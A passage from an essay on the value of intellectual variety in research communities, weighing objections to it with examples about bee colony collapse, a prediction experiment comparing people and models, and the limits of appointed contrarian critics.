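One objection to variety is that it takes effort away from better options. This is right when people already know fairly well which options are better, as when the bee funder is 99% sure about mites, or when mistakes are quick to fix. If a forage study took a day, the field could study mites first and lose little by being wrong. Variety also doesn't make up for weak judgment. In Li's experiment, people averaged 0.13 and models 0.40 on the harder predictions about race, which involved pairs of features. Even the pooled human score, 0.35, was below the average model's.

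A second objection is that communities ought to converge when the evidence is strong. Hospitals, for example, don't need a range of views on whether doctors should wash their hands. The difficulty is knowing how strong the evidence is. A randomized trial with 400 colonies can justify convergence, but agreement among 71 researchers can't if most of them asked similar assistants. A community should therefore judge the evidence for a claim as someone would who didn't know how many people believed it.

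Contrarian roles can also become a ritual. If an appointed critic objects to 95% of bad plans but also to 90% of good ones, an objection raises the odds that a plan is bad by only about 6%, and colleagues will soon learn to ignore it. This problem is worst with critics whose only job is to disagree. It applies much less to a researcher who really thinks forage is the main cause and has the money for three summers of fieldwork, because whether the colonies survive doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the role.
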